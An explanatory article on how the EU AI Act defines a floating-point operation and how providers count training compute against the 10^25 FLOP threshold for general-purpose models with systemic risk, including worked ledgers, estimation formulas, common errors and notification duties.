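# How the EU AI Act defines and counts floating-point operations

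## What the definition says and what depends on it

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single calculation on numbers that a computer stores in floating-point form, which is roughly scientific notation in binary. The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, defines the FLOP in Article 3(67) and uses it to measure the computation used to train an AI model. The definition matters for only one comparison, which is whether training a general-purpose model took more than 10^25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). If it did, the model is presumed to belong to a stricter class. Its provider, the company or body that puts it on the EU market under its own name, then has duties that providers of smaller models usually do not have.

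### From the unit to the stricter class

Article 51(2) presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high impact capabilities" when the cumulative computation used to train it is greater than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the current text. Under Article 51(1)(a), a model with such capabilities is a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, the Act's name for the class subject to stricter rules.

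The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the definitions of the terms in that rule. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that developers can build into many products (Article 3(63)). High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models (Article 3(64)). Systemic risk is a risk that is specific to those capabilities, can spread along the value chain, and has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole (Article 3(65)).

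The Act uses computation as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk, so the stricter duties can apply to a model that nobody has shown to be dangerous. A provider can contest the presumption that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. A model below that threshold can still face the stricter duties if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

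The European Commission's *Recital 111* page gives the lawmakers' reasons for using computation to approximate capability (recitals are the explanatory preamble of an EU law). People may understand a model's full range of capabilities only after it is on the market, which is late for a rule about risk. When the Act entered into force in August 2024, training computation was "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains the practical advantages in more detail. Developers can calculate the figure before release and estimate it before training starts, and research on scaling has found that models trained with more computation tend to perform better. The paper also calls training computation a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk, and recommends it only as a first filter.

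The provider of a model in the stricter class must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. These duties are in addition to the documentation and copyright duties for providers of general-purpose models.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a second, much lower threshold, treating a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This threshold is not in the Act. The Commission derived it from a recital that describes models with at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets inside a model), and checked it against eight models of about that size, whose training took from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23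 FLOP. The threshold is only indicative. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, and a model below the threshold can be general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

### The definition, phrase by phrase

Article 3(67) begins with "any mathematical operation or assignment". Mathematical operations include addition, multiplication and division. In programming, an assignment stores a value under a name, as when a program sets a total to zero or replaces it with a new total.

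The operation must be one "involving floating-point numbers". This wording is broad enough to include a chip multiplying a floating-point number by a whole number.

The definition describes floating-point numbers as "a subset of the real numbers". They are only a subset because a computer with finite memory can't represent all of the infinitely many real numbers. Under the definition, a computer typically stores each one as an integer "of fixed precision" multiplied by a power of a fixed base, where the exponent is also an integer. For example, 6.5 is 13 × 2^-1, where the integer is 13, the base is 2 and the exponent is -1. The point is called "floating" because changing the exponent moves the binary point, so 13 × 2^3 is 104 and 13 × 2^-4 is 0.8125.

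"Fixed precision" means that the integer has a set number of digits. For example, 6.5 is 13 × 2⁻¹, and 13 in binary is 1101, which takes four digits. A format with only three digits has to round 6.5 to 6 or 7. The Act sets no minimum number of digits, so even a number with very few qualifies.

The description doesn't say that the exponent must be able to vary, although floating-point numbers are named for this property. Taken alone, the description would also fit the plain integer 13, which is 13 × 2^0, so the requirement has to come from the defined term itself.

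### A count, and how it grows

The floating-point operation (FLOP), as defined in Article 3(67), measures an amount of computation. A chip's speed is measured in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, whose peak speed is 312 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. One A100 running at that speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 of these chips running for a week, or 1,000 running for a year. In practice it would take longer, because real training never sustains the peak speed.

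A total number of operations is easy to confuse with a number of operations per second, partly because "FLOPs" can mean either. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an early legal analysis of the political agreement on the Act, gives the threshold as a cumulative amount, but a footnote defines FLOPs as operations per second. A computer would need about 32 billion A100s to perform 10^25 operations per second.

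Most of the work in a neural network consists of multiplying a list of input numbers by a grid of parameters. For each output, the computer multiplies every input by its corresponding parameter and adds up the products. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million parameters. Processing one token, a unit of text that is often a word or part of one, takes a million multiplications and 999,000 additions in that layer, or almost two operations per parameter.

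The same ratio holds approximately for the whole model. A forward pass, which runs data through the model to get an output, takes about 20 billion FLOP per token for a model with 10 billion parameters. This estimate is for a model that uses all its parameters for every token, and it leaves out the work of relating tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, bringing the total to about six operations per parameter per token.

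### Where the words and the counting diverge

Taken literally, the phrase "or assignment" would increase that count. Each time the computer adds a product to the running total, it also stores the new total, which is an assignment involving a floating-point number. Each parameter would therefore require three operations per token instead of two, or four if the program also stores the product separately. With one assignment per parameter, a training run of 7 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual count would come to 1.05 × 10^25 and cross the threshold without any change to the model.

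The European Commission's guidelines give two methods for counting operations, and neither includes assignments. One multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens by six, with no term for assignments. The other starts from the peak speed of the chips, which measures only arithmetic. Leaving assignments out makes sense because how often a program stores an intermediate result depends on the software and the chip. If assignments counted, two companies could train identical models and report different totals.

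A literal reading can also lower the count. Modern chips usually multiply and add in one fused instruction, and someone could argue that this is one "mathematical operation", which would halve the total. Chip makers count it as two, and so, in effect, does the formula with the factor of six.

The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has committed to enforcing the Act based on the guidelines, and the Court seems very unlikely to prefer a count that varies with the compiler. The word "assignment" is therefore more a drafting defect than a practical risk for providers today.

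Integers pose a more serious problem because the usual count can differ from the legal text in a way that no convention about storage resolves. Arithmetic on integers alone involves no floating-point numbers, so it falls outside Article 3(67). Two US measures cover integer operations as well. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its general reporting threshold at 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". California's SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI models, uses the same figure and phrase.

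Heim and Koessler advised the EU to write "operations" instead, so that the threshold would still apply if the technology changed and would match the American one. They also noted that most training still used floating-point arithmetic, which is why the exclusion of other operations has attracted little attention. The exclusion may first matter for synthetic data, meaning training material that a model produces. Recital 111 includes the computation used to generate this data, but developers can run a finished model largely in 8-bit integers to save money. Under a strict reading of the definition, much of that computation would not count toward the total.

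A provider who relied on this would escape only the automatic presumption of high-impact capabilities. Article 51(1)(a) would still cover the model if it had such capabilities, whatever arithmetic produced them, and the Commission could still designate it by decision.

Some number formats fall between the two kinds. To save memory, a chip may store one exponent for a block of, say, 32 numbers, with only a short integer for each number. Article 3(67) can be read to cover these numbers, because each value is still an integer scaled by a power of a fixed base, and the definition doesn't require each number to have its own exponent. The exponent still varies from block to block. The word "typically" also leaves room for such formats, since it describes the usual representation without requiring it.

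The better reading is that block formats count, though neither the Act nor the guidelines address them by name. The counter-argument is that a chip multiplying two such blocks multiplies the short integers and deals with the exponents once, at the end, so nearly all the work is integer arithmetic. But ordinary floating-point multiplication also involves integer multiplication. To multiply 6.5 by 6, a chip can take 13 × 2^-1 and 3 × 2^1, multiply 13 by 3 and add the exponents, which gives 39 × 2^0. If integer multiplication inside the circuit excluded an operation from the definition, the definition would cover very little.

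### Sixteen bits, eight bits, four bits

Developers used to train AI models mostly with 32-bit numbers, then moved to 16-bit ones, and now do part of the work in 8 or even 4 bits. Numbers with fewer bits are less exact but faster to process. The European Commission says an operation on 4-bit numbers should count as much as one on 32-bit numbers: "all operations should be counted equally, independently of floating-point precision".

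Under the rule, precision does not affect the count for a given model and amount of training data, because the numbers of parameters and tokens stay the same. Training in 8 bits only finishes sooner. If the rule weighted each operation by its number of bits, a provider could halve its total by moving from 16 bits to 8.

For a given number of chip-hours, the total FLOP depends heavily on the precision the chips run at. One of the Commission's worked examples is a language model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. With a 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed 50% utilisation (the share of peak speed that the run achieves), the total is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. If the chips worked twice as fast in 8 bits at the same utilisation, the same chip-hours would yield about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and a further doubling at 4 bits would yield 2.6 × 10^24. A provider who calculates from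 chip-hours therefore has to use the peak speed for the precision the chips ran at. Using the 16-bit figure for an 8-bit run would understate the total by half.

Counting operations equally at every precision is reasonable if the aim is to approximate capability. Developers adopt a lower precision where they expect the model to be nearly as good, so an 8-bit operation in a successful run probably contributes almost as much to capability as the 16-bit operation it replaced. The approximation is likely to be less accurate at 4 bits, where rounding is much coarser.

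### How the text and the figure came about

The history of the figure is better documented than that of the wording. The Commission's original 2021 proposal placed few demands on the makers of underlying models, and computation entered the negotiations late. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a July 2023 research paper had suggested 10^26 FLOP as an example of a simple threshold for potentially dangerous models. Negotiators from Parliament, Council and Commission discussed values from 10^21 to 10^26, a 100,000-fold range.

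Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023), citing the news site Euractiv, reported that by 7 December 2023 negotiators had a compromise document with an automatic "systemic" category above 10^25. The political agreement followed within days, but outsiders could not at first be sure what it contained. *Interpreting the EU’s Political Agreement on the AI Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, attributed 10^25 to earlier drafts and called the final criteria unclear. According to White & Case's *The pre-final text of the EU’s AI Act leaked online* (2024), the consolidated text leaked on 22 January 2024, and all 27 member states endorsed the law on 2 February.

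The most likely reason the EU chose 10^25 rather than the American 10^26 is that its negotiators wanted to cover models that already existed. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker (2023) objected on 9 December that the threshold was too high, and thought that only GPT-4, possibly Gemini and one or two other models exceeded it. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler likewise found a handful of models above 10^25 and none officially reported above 10^26. In their interpretation, the EU meant to cover the most advanced models of the time, while the US meant to cover the models that would follow.

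The word "assignment" in the definition may have come from a software manual. Keil's *What Is a Floating-point Operation?*, a help page for programmers of small embedded chips, last reviewed in February 2021, describes a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation "or assignment that involves floating-point numbers". The first half of Article 3(67) is almost identical. The word makes sense on the help page because the page is about the programming language C, in which assignment is an operator like plus or minus. The drafters didn't necessarily copy the page, since it and the Act could both have drawn on something older. Copying would explain how a word that nobody uses when counting training computation ended up in the definition. Keil's version also contrasts floating-point operations with "binary integer operations", a contrast that the Act leaves implicit.

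The EU amended the Act in the summer of 2026 but did not change the definition of a floating-point operation or the compute threshold. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrites the definition of a safety component in Article 3 and adds two definitions of company sizes. It does not amend Articles 51 to 55. The marked-up text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows no change to point 67, which defines a floating-point operation, and the European Commission's version of Article 51, consolidated as of 27 July 2026, still has the threshold at 10^25.

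## Deciding which computation counts

Article 51(2) refers only to the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training. According to recital 111, this covers work meant to make the model more capable "prior to deployment", including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, selected set.

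Annex A.1 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) turns the recital into a general rule. The Commission expects providers to account for all computation that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. It considers a complete list impossible because training methods change so quickly, so it gives examples of what to include and leave out. The latest version of the guidelines on the official download page is dated 18 July 2025.

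The general rule applies only to the 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk. For models without systemic risk, the guidelines define "training compute" as only the computation that directly contributes to parameter updates. A small developer checking its model against the 10^23 threshold can therefore ignore the computation it used to generate data. A developer whose model might be near 10^25 must include it, because the Commission requires the wider count when determining whether a model has systemic risk. If parameter updates took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and generating synthetic data took another 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

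### One model, one running total

A provider also needs to know where one model ends and the next begins. The boundary is often unclear because developers distil models into smaller ones, merge them and keep training them after release. The Commission therefore defines a model broadly in section 2.2 of the guidelines. A model's lifecycle begins at the start of its large pre-training run, and any later development by the provider, before or after release, is part of the same model.

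The total therefore keeps growing. A model that went on sale at 9 × 10^24 FLOP crosses the threshold if its provider uses another 1.5 × 10^24 to train it further the following year. The words "prior to deployment" in recital 111 seem to exclude this later training. They are consistent with the lifecycle rule if each updated version is a new deployment, but the Commission doesn't say this explicitly.

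Under the draft rule in the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, published in April 2025, a provider's modification of its own model could create a distinct model if the modification took more than about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The final rule is simpler and harder to circumvent, because a provider can't restart the count by calling an update a new model.

The start of the pre-training run identifies the model, but computation done before then can also count. For example, providers usually generate synthetic data for pre-training before the run begins, and the computation used to generate that data counts.

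### What goes into the count

Pre-training and fine-tuning count because they update the model's parameters directly. Fine-tuning for safety, such as teaching a model to refuse criminal requests, counts too. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, so that a threshold never discourages it. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, advise against such exemptions because safety training and capability training are hard to separate. The choice seems to make little difference to the total so far. Erben and colleagues estimate that one main stage of fine-tuning for Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 1% as much computation as its pre-training.

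The computation used to generate synthetic data counts if the data is not publicly accessible, even for samples the provider threw away. In the Commission's example, a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The computation for all 100 counts, because the provider needed all of them to find those 10.

Erben and colleagues wrote their study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), and the JRC (2025) says its experts' work informed the guidelines. But the Commission did not follow the study on synthetic data. The study's framework would leave out general-purpose synthetic data altogether because, they argue, anyone can reuse it to train other models, much like text written by people. They also acknowledge that recital 111 mentions synthetic data generation, which the Commission could hardly have ignored.

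If a provider averages two models together, or starts training from an existing model, the total also includes the computation used to produce the original weights. Suppose two specialised models share a base that took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and each took another 10^24 to specialise. The merged model's total should be 8 × 10^24 FLOP, since the provider trained the base only once. Erben and colleagues proposed a more lenient rule for models assembled from existing parts, counting only the computation for the largest part. They conceded that a provider could use this rule to hide computation.

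### What stays out

The Commission lists six examples of computation that a provider need not include:

- **Public synthetic data.** The computation behind it stays out because a provider may be unable to tell it apart from other public data.
- **Evaluations and red-teaming** (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). These are diagnostic and do not make the model more capable. If the provider then trains on the transcripts, the exclusion presumably no longer applies.
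- **Research that helps only through what people learn from it.** This covers exploratory projects and failed experiments in generating data.
- **Training the parent model in distillation**, where a new model learns from the outputs of an existing one.
- **Training auxiliary models**, such as a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training.
- **Recomputation to save memory.** The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. Some developers delete these and calculate them again, which costs up to two extra operations per parameter per token and teaches the model nothing new.

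The third exclusion is hard to reconcile with the rule on discarded samples. A provider that rejects 90 of 100 samples has to count the computation used to generate all 100, while a provider whose data experiment fails counts none of the computation it used. A provider that tries ten ways of generating data and uses the output of one could call the other nine failed experiments or call their output discarded data. The first reading fits the Commission's wording better if the nine were separate trials, but a provider close to the threshold has an incentive to describe them that way.

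A provider doesn't count the computation used to generate synthetic text that anyone can download, but if it starts from a downloaded model, it counts all the computation used to train that model. The Commission's reason for excluding public synthetic text doesn't apply to model weights, because a provider always knows whose weights it started from.

### A worked ledger

A hypothetical provider trains a 250-billion-parameter model on 5 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, pre-training takes 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Part of the training data came from a 400-billion-parameter model, which generated 2 trillion tokens, of which the provider kept a tenth. Generating text needs only forward passes, at two operations per parameter per token, so generating all 2 trillion tokens took 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) = 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Reinforcement learning, in which the model produces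 answers and is trained to favour those that score well, took another 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The excluded items are also hypothetical, but their sizes are plausible.

| Item | FLOP performed | FLOP counted |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.5 × 10^24 | 7.5 × 10^24 |
| Generating synthetic data, including rejected samples | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning, including its samples | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
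| Training the model that wrote the data | 3.6 × 10^25 | 0 |
| Recomputation to save memory in pre-training | 2.5 × 10^24 | 0 |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | 1.0 × 10^24 | 0 |
| Training the reward model | 1.0 × 10^23 | 0 |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | 5.0 × 10^22 | 0 |
| **Total** | **5.0 × 10^25** | **1.03 × 10^25** |

The model is just over the threshold. If the provider counted only the samples it kept, the second row would fall to 1.6 × 10^23 and the total to 8.9 × 10^24, which would put the model below the threshold and in a different class.

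Small exemptions would matter just as much for the model in the table. Erben and colleagues suggested letting providers leave activities out of detailed tracking if those activities together made up less than 20% of the total, but the Commission did not adopt this. Reinforcement learning is about 12% of the model's total, and without it the total would be 9.1 × 10^24, below the Act's 10^25 threshold.

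The provider can also lower its total by publishing the synthetic data. On a literal reading, the whole second row is then excluded, leaving 8.7 × 10^24. The Commission sets no condition about who published the data or when. Casper and colleagues also favour excluding open resources, but they suggest counting any that the developer itself released shortly before the project began, for example within six months. A similar rule would fit easily into Annex A.1. For now, the main deterrent to publishing the data is that competitors could use it.

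### Samples generated during reinforcement learning

The 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning covers both generating answers, which takes forward passes, and then training on some or all of them. The Commission's list does not mention generating the answers. If the provider in the ledger generates three tokens for every one it trains on, generation and training each take 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Leaving out generation would reduce the total to 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

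Generating the answers should count because they contribute to the model's capabilities, which is all the general rule requires, and because they are non-public data produced by a model. Erben and colleagues reached the same conclusion for AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that learned by playing against itself. Generating each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it took about 10^11, so counting only the parameter updates would have missed nearly all the computation. They would include the generation because the games were useful mainly to the model learning from them.

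The Commission's list names synthetic data but not these samples. That omission gives a provider only a weak argument for excluding them, because the Commission expressly calls the list incomplete. Running the reward model to score the answers probably counts too, since the exclusion covers only the computation used to *train* auxiliary models.

These questions used to involve tiny amounts of computation. But Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025, used about 20% of its computation after pre-training. At that share, how samples are counted can easily move a model across the threshold.

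### Distillation and the unreleased parent

The training of the model that generated the data is by far the largest excluded item. Training on another model's outputs is a form of distillation, so the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the parent model are not counted, although the forward passes that generated its non-public outputs are.

Those forward passes can require a lot of computation. In one kind of distillation, the parent supplies a probability for every possible next token, and the smaller student model learns to match these probabilities. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter parent supplies them for 10 trillion tokens to train a 30-billion-parameter student. The student's own training takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP and the parent's forward passes take 8 × 10^24, for a total of 9.8 × 10^24. The Commission does not say whether such probabilities are "synthetic data", but they clearly contribute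 to the student's capabilities.

Critics object that the parent model's training contributes too. Casper and colleagues call leaving it out the "distillation loophole" and would count all the computation a developer uses upstream of the final system. They cite DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted $6 million budget excluded the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, from which it was partly distilled. They had said the Commission's draft counted teacher models, but the final guidelines expressly exclude the parent's training.

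Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe how a developer could exploit this by training a parent model above the threshold, never releasing it, and selling a distilled model that stays below. They propose either putting the distilled model in the stricter class whenever its parent exceeds the threshold, or lowering the EU threshold for such models to 10^24 FLOP. The second proposal assumes that distillation reduces computation by a factor of up to about ten, which looks too generous as a general rule. Some of their examples concern a tenfold reduction in model size rather than computation, and in the comparison they plot, the best distilled models needed 60% less computation, a reduction by a factor of 2.5.

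There is still a good case for the exclusion. Erben and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably say how much of a parent's training contributes to the quality of its outputs. One public dataset they mention drew on 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed training computation. Counting a parent's computation in full would also be absurd, because a tiny phone model would count as having systemic risk if it had learned from a large enough parent. If the parent is on the EU market, its provider already has the stricter duties for it.

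That last argument fails for a parent model that never goes on sale, which is the case Pistillo and Villalobos worry about most. Section 3.1.2 of the guidelines may cover this case, because the Commission treats a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others. Producing the training data for a commercial model is arguably such a process. If so, the hidden parent's provider would have duties for it even though its training adds nothing to the student's total. The Commission has not confirmed this reading, and it would still have to find out that the parent exists.

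Computation that a released model uses to answer its users is also not counted. A forward pass counts if it produces a training sample but not if it produces an answer for a customer. This follows from recital 111, and the Commission could not have changed it in guidelines. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, calls this the loophole most clearly identified in the literature and least addressed by lawmakers. A developer can train a smaller model and let it reason for longer or try each problem many times.

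### When someone else modifies the model

The running total covers computation done by the provider or on its behalf. Under section 3.2 of the guidelines, another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The Commission expects a change of this size to alter the model significantly, though it calls the criterion only indicative.

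Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a much lower figure, 15%, for how much fine-tuning should count under the American executive order. They chose it because a published scaling law implies that a measurable improvement, a 2% reduction in the model's prediction error, takes roughly this much extra training. By the same law, a third more computation reduces the error by about 4%.

The Commission made the limit relative because the same modification takes more computation on a larger model. The AI Office had proposed fixed amounts in April 2025, and the Commission kept modified versions of them as fallbacks. If the modifier doesn't know how much computation was used to train the original model and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP for an original model with systemic risk, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For other general-purpose models it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

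Suppose a company fine-tunes a model with systemic risk using 5 × 10^24 FLOP. If it knows that the original model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, its limit is 10^25 FLOP and it does not become a provider. If it cannot know the original's training compute, its limit is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so it becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk and has to notify the Commission.

The April text also had a rule for original models just below the threshold. If the original and the modification together exceeded 10^25 FLOP, and the modifier could be expected to know this, the modifier took on the stricter duties. The final guidelines have no such rule. A company can now take a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and add 2.5 × 10^24, which is less than a third of the original compute. The total is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, but under the indicative criterion the company is not the modified model's provider,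 and the original provider does not have to count another company's work. The same can happen with any original model trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

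## Calculating the total, notifying the Commission and contesting the presumption

Training clusters do not normally keep a running total of the floating-point operations they perform, so a provider has to estimate it. Annex A.2 of the European Commission's guidelines gives two methods. The provider can start from the chips and estimate how many operations they performed, or start from the model and estimate how many operations its training required. It may use either method, combine them or choose another, as long as the result is accurate enough.

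### Counting from the chips

The hardware-based formula is C = N × L × H × U, where C is the total in FLOP. The right-hand column below describes a hypothetical run on Nvidia H100s in 16-bit arithmetic.

| Symbol | Meaning | Hypothetical run |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of chips | 10,000 |
| L | Duration of use, in seconds | 3,024,000 (35 days) |
| H | Peak speed of one chip, in FLOP/s | 989 × 10^12 |
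| U | Utilisation, the average share of peak speed achieved | 40% |

The product is about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts the model over the threshold.

If the number of chips changes during the run, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds up the results. If the cluster mixes chips of different speeds, H is the average of those speeds, weighted by the number of each chip. For example, H is about 718 trillion FLOP/s for a cluster of 6,000 H100s and 4,000 A100s.

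Estimating compute from chip-hours and utilisation suits work that no simple formula describes, such as reinforcement learning that alternates between generating answers and training on them. The European Commission used this method for an image generator, Model B, whose makers had published only the chip type and the 200,000 chip-hours. The Commission assumed 50% utilisation and calculated about 10^23 FLOP. The method's weak point is utilisation, which can only be forecast before a run. A cluster's logs also cover everything the chips did, including evaluations and failed experiments that the provider may leave out of the total.

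### Counting from the model

The architecture-based method multiplies the number of full passes (a forward pass plus a backward pass) by the number of operations in each. For transformer-based large language models, the European Commission gives the approximation C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is the total number of operations, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. The forward pass uses two, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass uses four. The backward pass carries an error signal from the model's output back through its layers, with two calculations for each parameter. The first finds how the parameter should change by multiplying its input by the error signal and adding the result to a sum over many tokens. The second passes the signal back to the previous layer by multiplying it by the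 parameter and adding the product to another total. Updating the parameters adds very little because it happens only once per batch, and a batch can hold millions of tokens.

Suppose the model in the hypothetical run has 200 billion parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as the hardware count. For the Commission's Model A, with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, it gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The formula is convenient before training starts because the developer has usually chosen the parameter and token counts by then.

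Comparing the two methods is a check only if the provider measured utilisation independently. But developers often calculate utilisation from how fast the model processes tokens. In the hypothetical run, each chip processes about 331 tokens a second at 1.2 × 10^12 operations per token, which is 40% of its peak speed. Putting that 40% into the hardware formula gives 6 × P × D again.

The European Commission limits the approximation to "some dense large language models". In a dense model, every token uses every parameter. The model must also be large enough that the computation for relating tokens to one another, which the formula leaves out, is a negligible part of the total. A footnote says a model is large if it has many more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in its input context. This looks like a mistake, because every language model would qualify. A twelfth of a million-token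 context is about 83,000, and even small models have hundreds of millions of parameters.

The usual test compares a twelfth of the text's length in tokens with the model's width, which is the number of values the model uses to represent each token. A 200-billion-parameter model might have 100 layers and a width of about 13,000. Relating tokens to one another would then add about 5% to the total for texts of 8,000 tokens, but about 80% for texts of 128,000. A provider that trains on very long texts, even if only in a final stage, should calculate the operations for that stage separately.

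### Errors large enough to change the class

Chip makers often advertise a peak speed for sparse arithmetic, in which the chip skips numbers that are zero. For the H100 this is 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, twice the ordinary 16-bit figure. Training normally uses dense arithmetic, so a provider who used the advertised number would report 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP for the hypothetical run. Using the peak speed for the wrong precision can also double or halve the total. Neither error changes the total if the provider calculated utilisation against the same wrong peak, because 20% of 1,979 is the same speed as 40% of 989.

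Monitoring tools cause a different error. Many display a "GPU utilisation" figure that measures only the share of time the chip was active. A chip can be active 98% of the time and still run at 40% of its peak speed, because it spends much of that time moving data. Using 98% in the formula would give a total of 2.9 × 10^25.

A hardware count also includes operations repeated to save memory, which a provider may leave out of its total. If the developer repeats the whole forward pass, the chips perform eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. For the hypothetical run, hardware counters would then show about 53% utilisation and a total of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The provider can multiply that total by six-eighths to remove the repeated operations, which gives 1.2 × 10^25.

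A much larger error can come from applying the formula to a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. Suppose such a model has 1 trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token and trains on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 9 × 10^25 FLOP if all the parameters are counted, but 4.5 × 10^24, which is below the threshold, if only the active ones are. The lower figure is right because the chips never perform the other operations. The European Commission makes this mistake easy by defining P as the *total* number of parameters, although it restricts the formula to dense models. It gives no version for mixtures of experts, so a provider has to go back to the general rule and multiply the number of passes by the operations per pass. Erben and colleagues discuss how difficult it is to estimate compute for complex architectures and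 the need for standard methods.

Most of these errors make the total too high, so a provider might notify the Commission needlessly. Counting each training token only once in D makes the total too low. Model G in the guidelines made 164 passes over 61 billion tokens, so D is about 10 trillion, and a provider who used 61 billion would understate the total by a factor of 164.

### What the 30% margin allows

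The European Commission accepts an estimate that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The margin applies to the total, so a provider can estimate small items roughly. For example, a 50% error in a stage that makes up a tenth of the total changes the total by only 5%. The provider must still document its method, its assumptions and the uncertainty.

If a provider estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the margin is 2.7 × 10^24 either way, so the true total could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. The threshold lies within the margin of any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, so the true total could be on either side of it.

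The Commission's instructions depend on whether the *estimated* value meets the threshold, so an estimate of 9 × 10^24 does not by itself require notification. But the Commission also says that a provider may have to notify it before training ends if the provider can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to cross the threshold. That would apply to a provider at 9 × 10^24 who has already planned enough fine-tuning to cross it.

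Article 51(2) applies the 10^25 threshold to the computation itself, so the margin does not raise it to 1.3 × 10^25. A model that took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has crossed the 10^25 threshold, even if its provider's estimate of 9 × 10^24 was within the permitted error. Good records would matter in that case because Article 101 allows fines only for intentional or negligent infringements. A provider whose two methods give 9.5 × 10^24 and 1.1 × 10^25 would have trouble defending the lower figure if it chose that figure only because it was lower.

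### Notifying the Commission

The current text of Article 52(1), on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, requires the provider to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the requirement or "it becomes known that it will be met". Providers usually know that a model will meet the requirement before it actually does. Developers allocate chips and plan their budgets long before training, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the large pre-training run starts and to notify it if the estimate is over the threshold.

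The two-week notification period for the hypothetical run begins before training starts, when the provider estimates from its plan that the run will take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The run performs about 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP a day and passes 10^25 on its thirtieth day. If the period began on that day, the provider could notify the Commission more than a week after training had ended.

The notification should give the compute to two significant figures (e.g. "1.2 × 10^25 FLOP") and describe how the provider estimated it, including any approximations. Two figures suggest more precision than a 30% margin supports, so the description of the method matters at least as much as the number. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that open-source providers must also notify.

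If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider has to keep monitoring the compute it has used and expects to use. The monitoring continues after release because later training by the provider adds to the same total.

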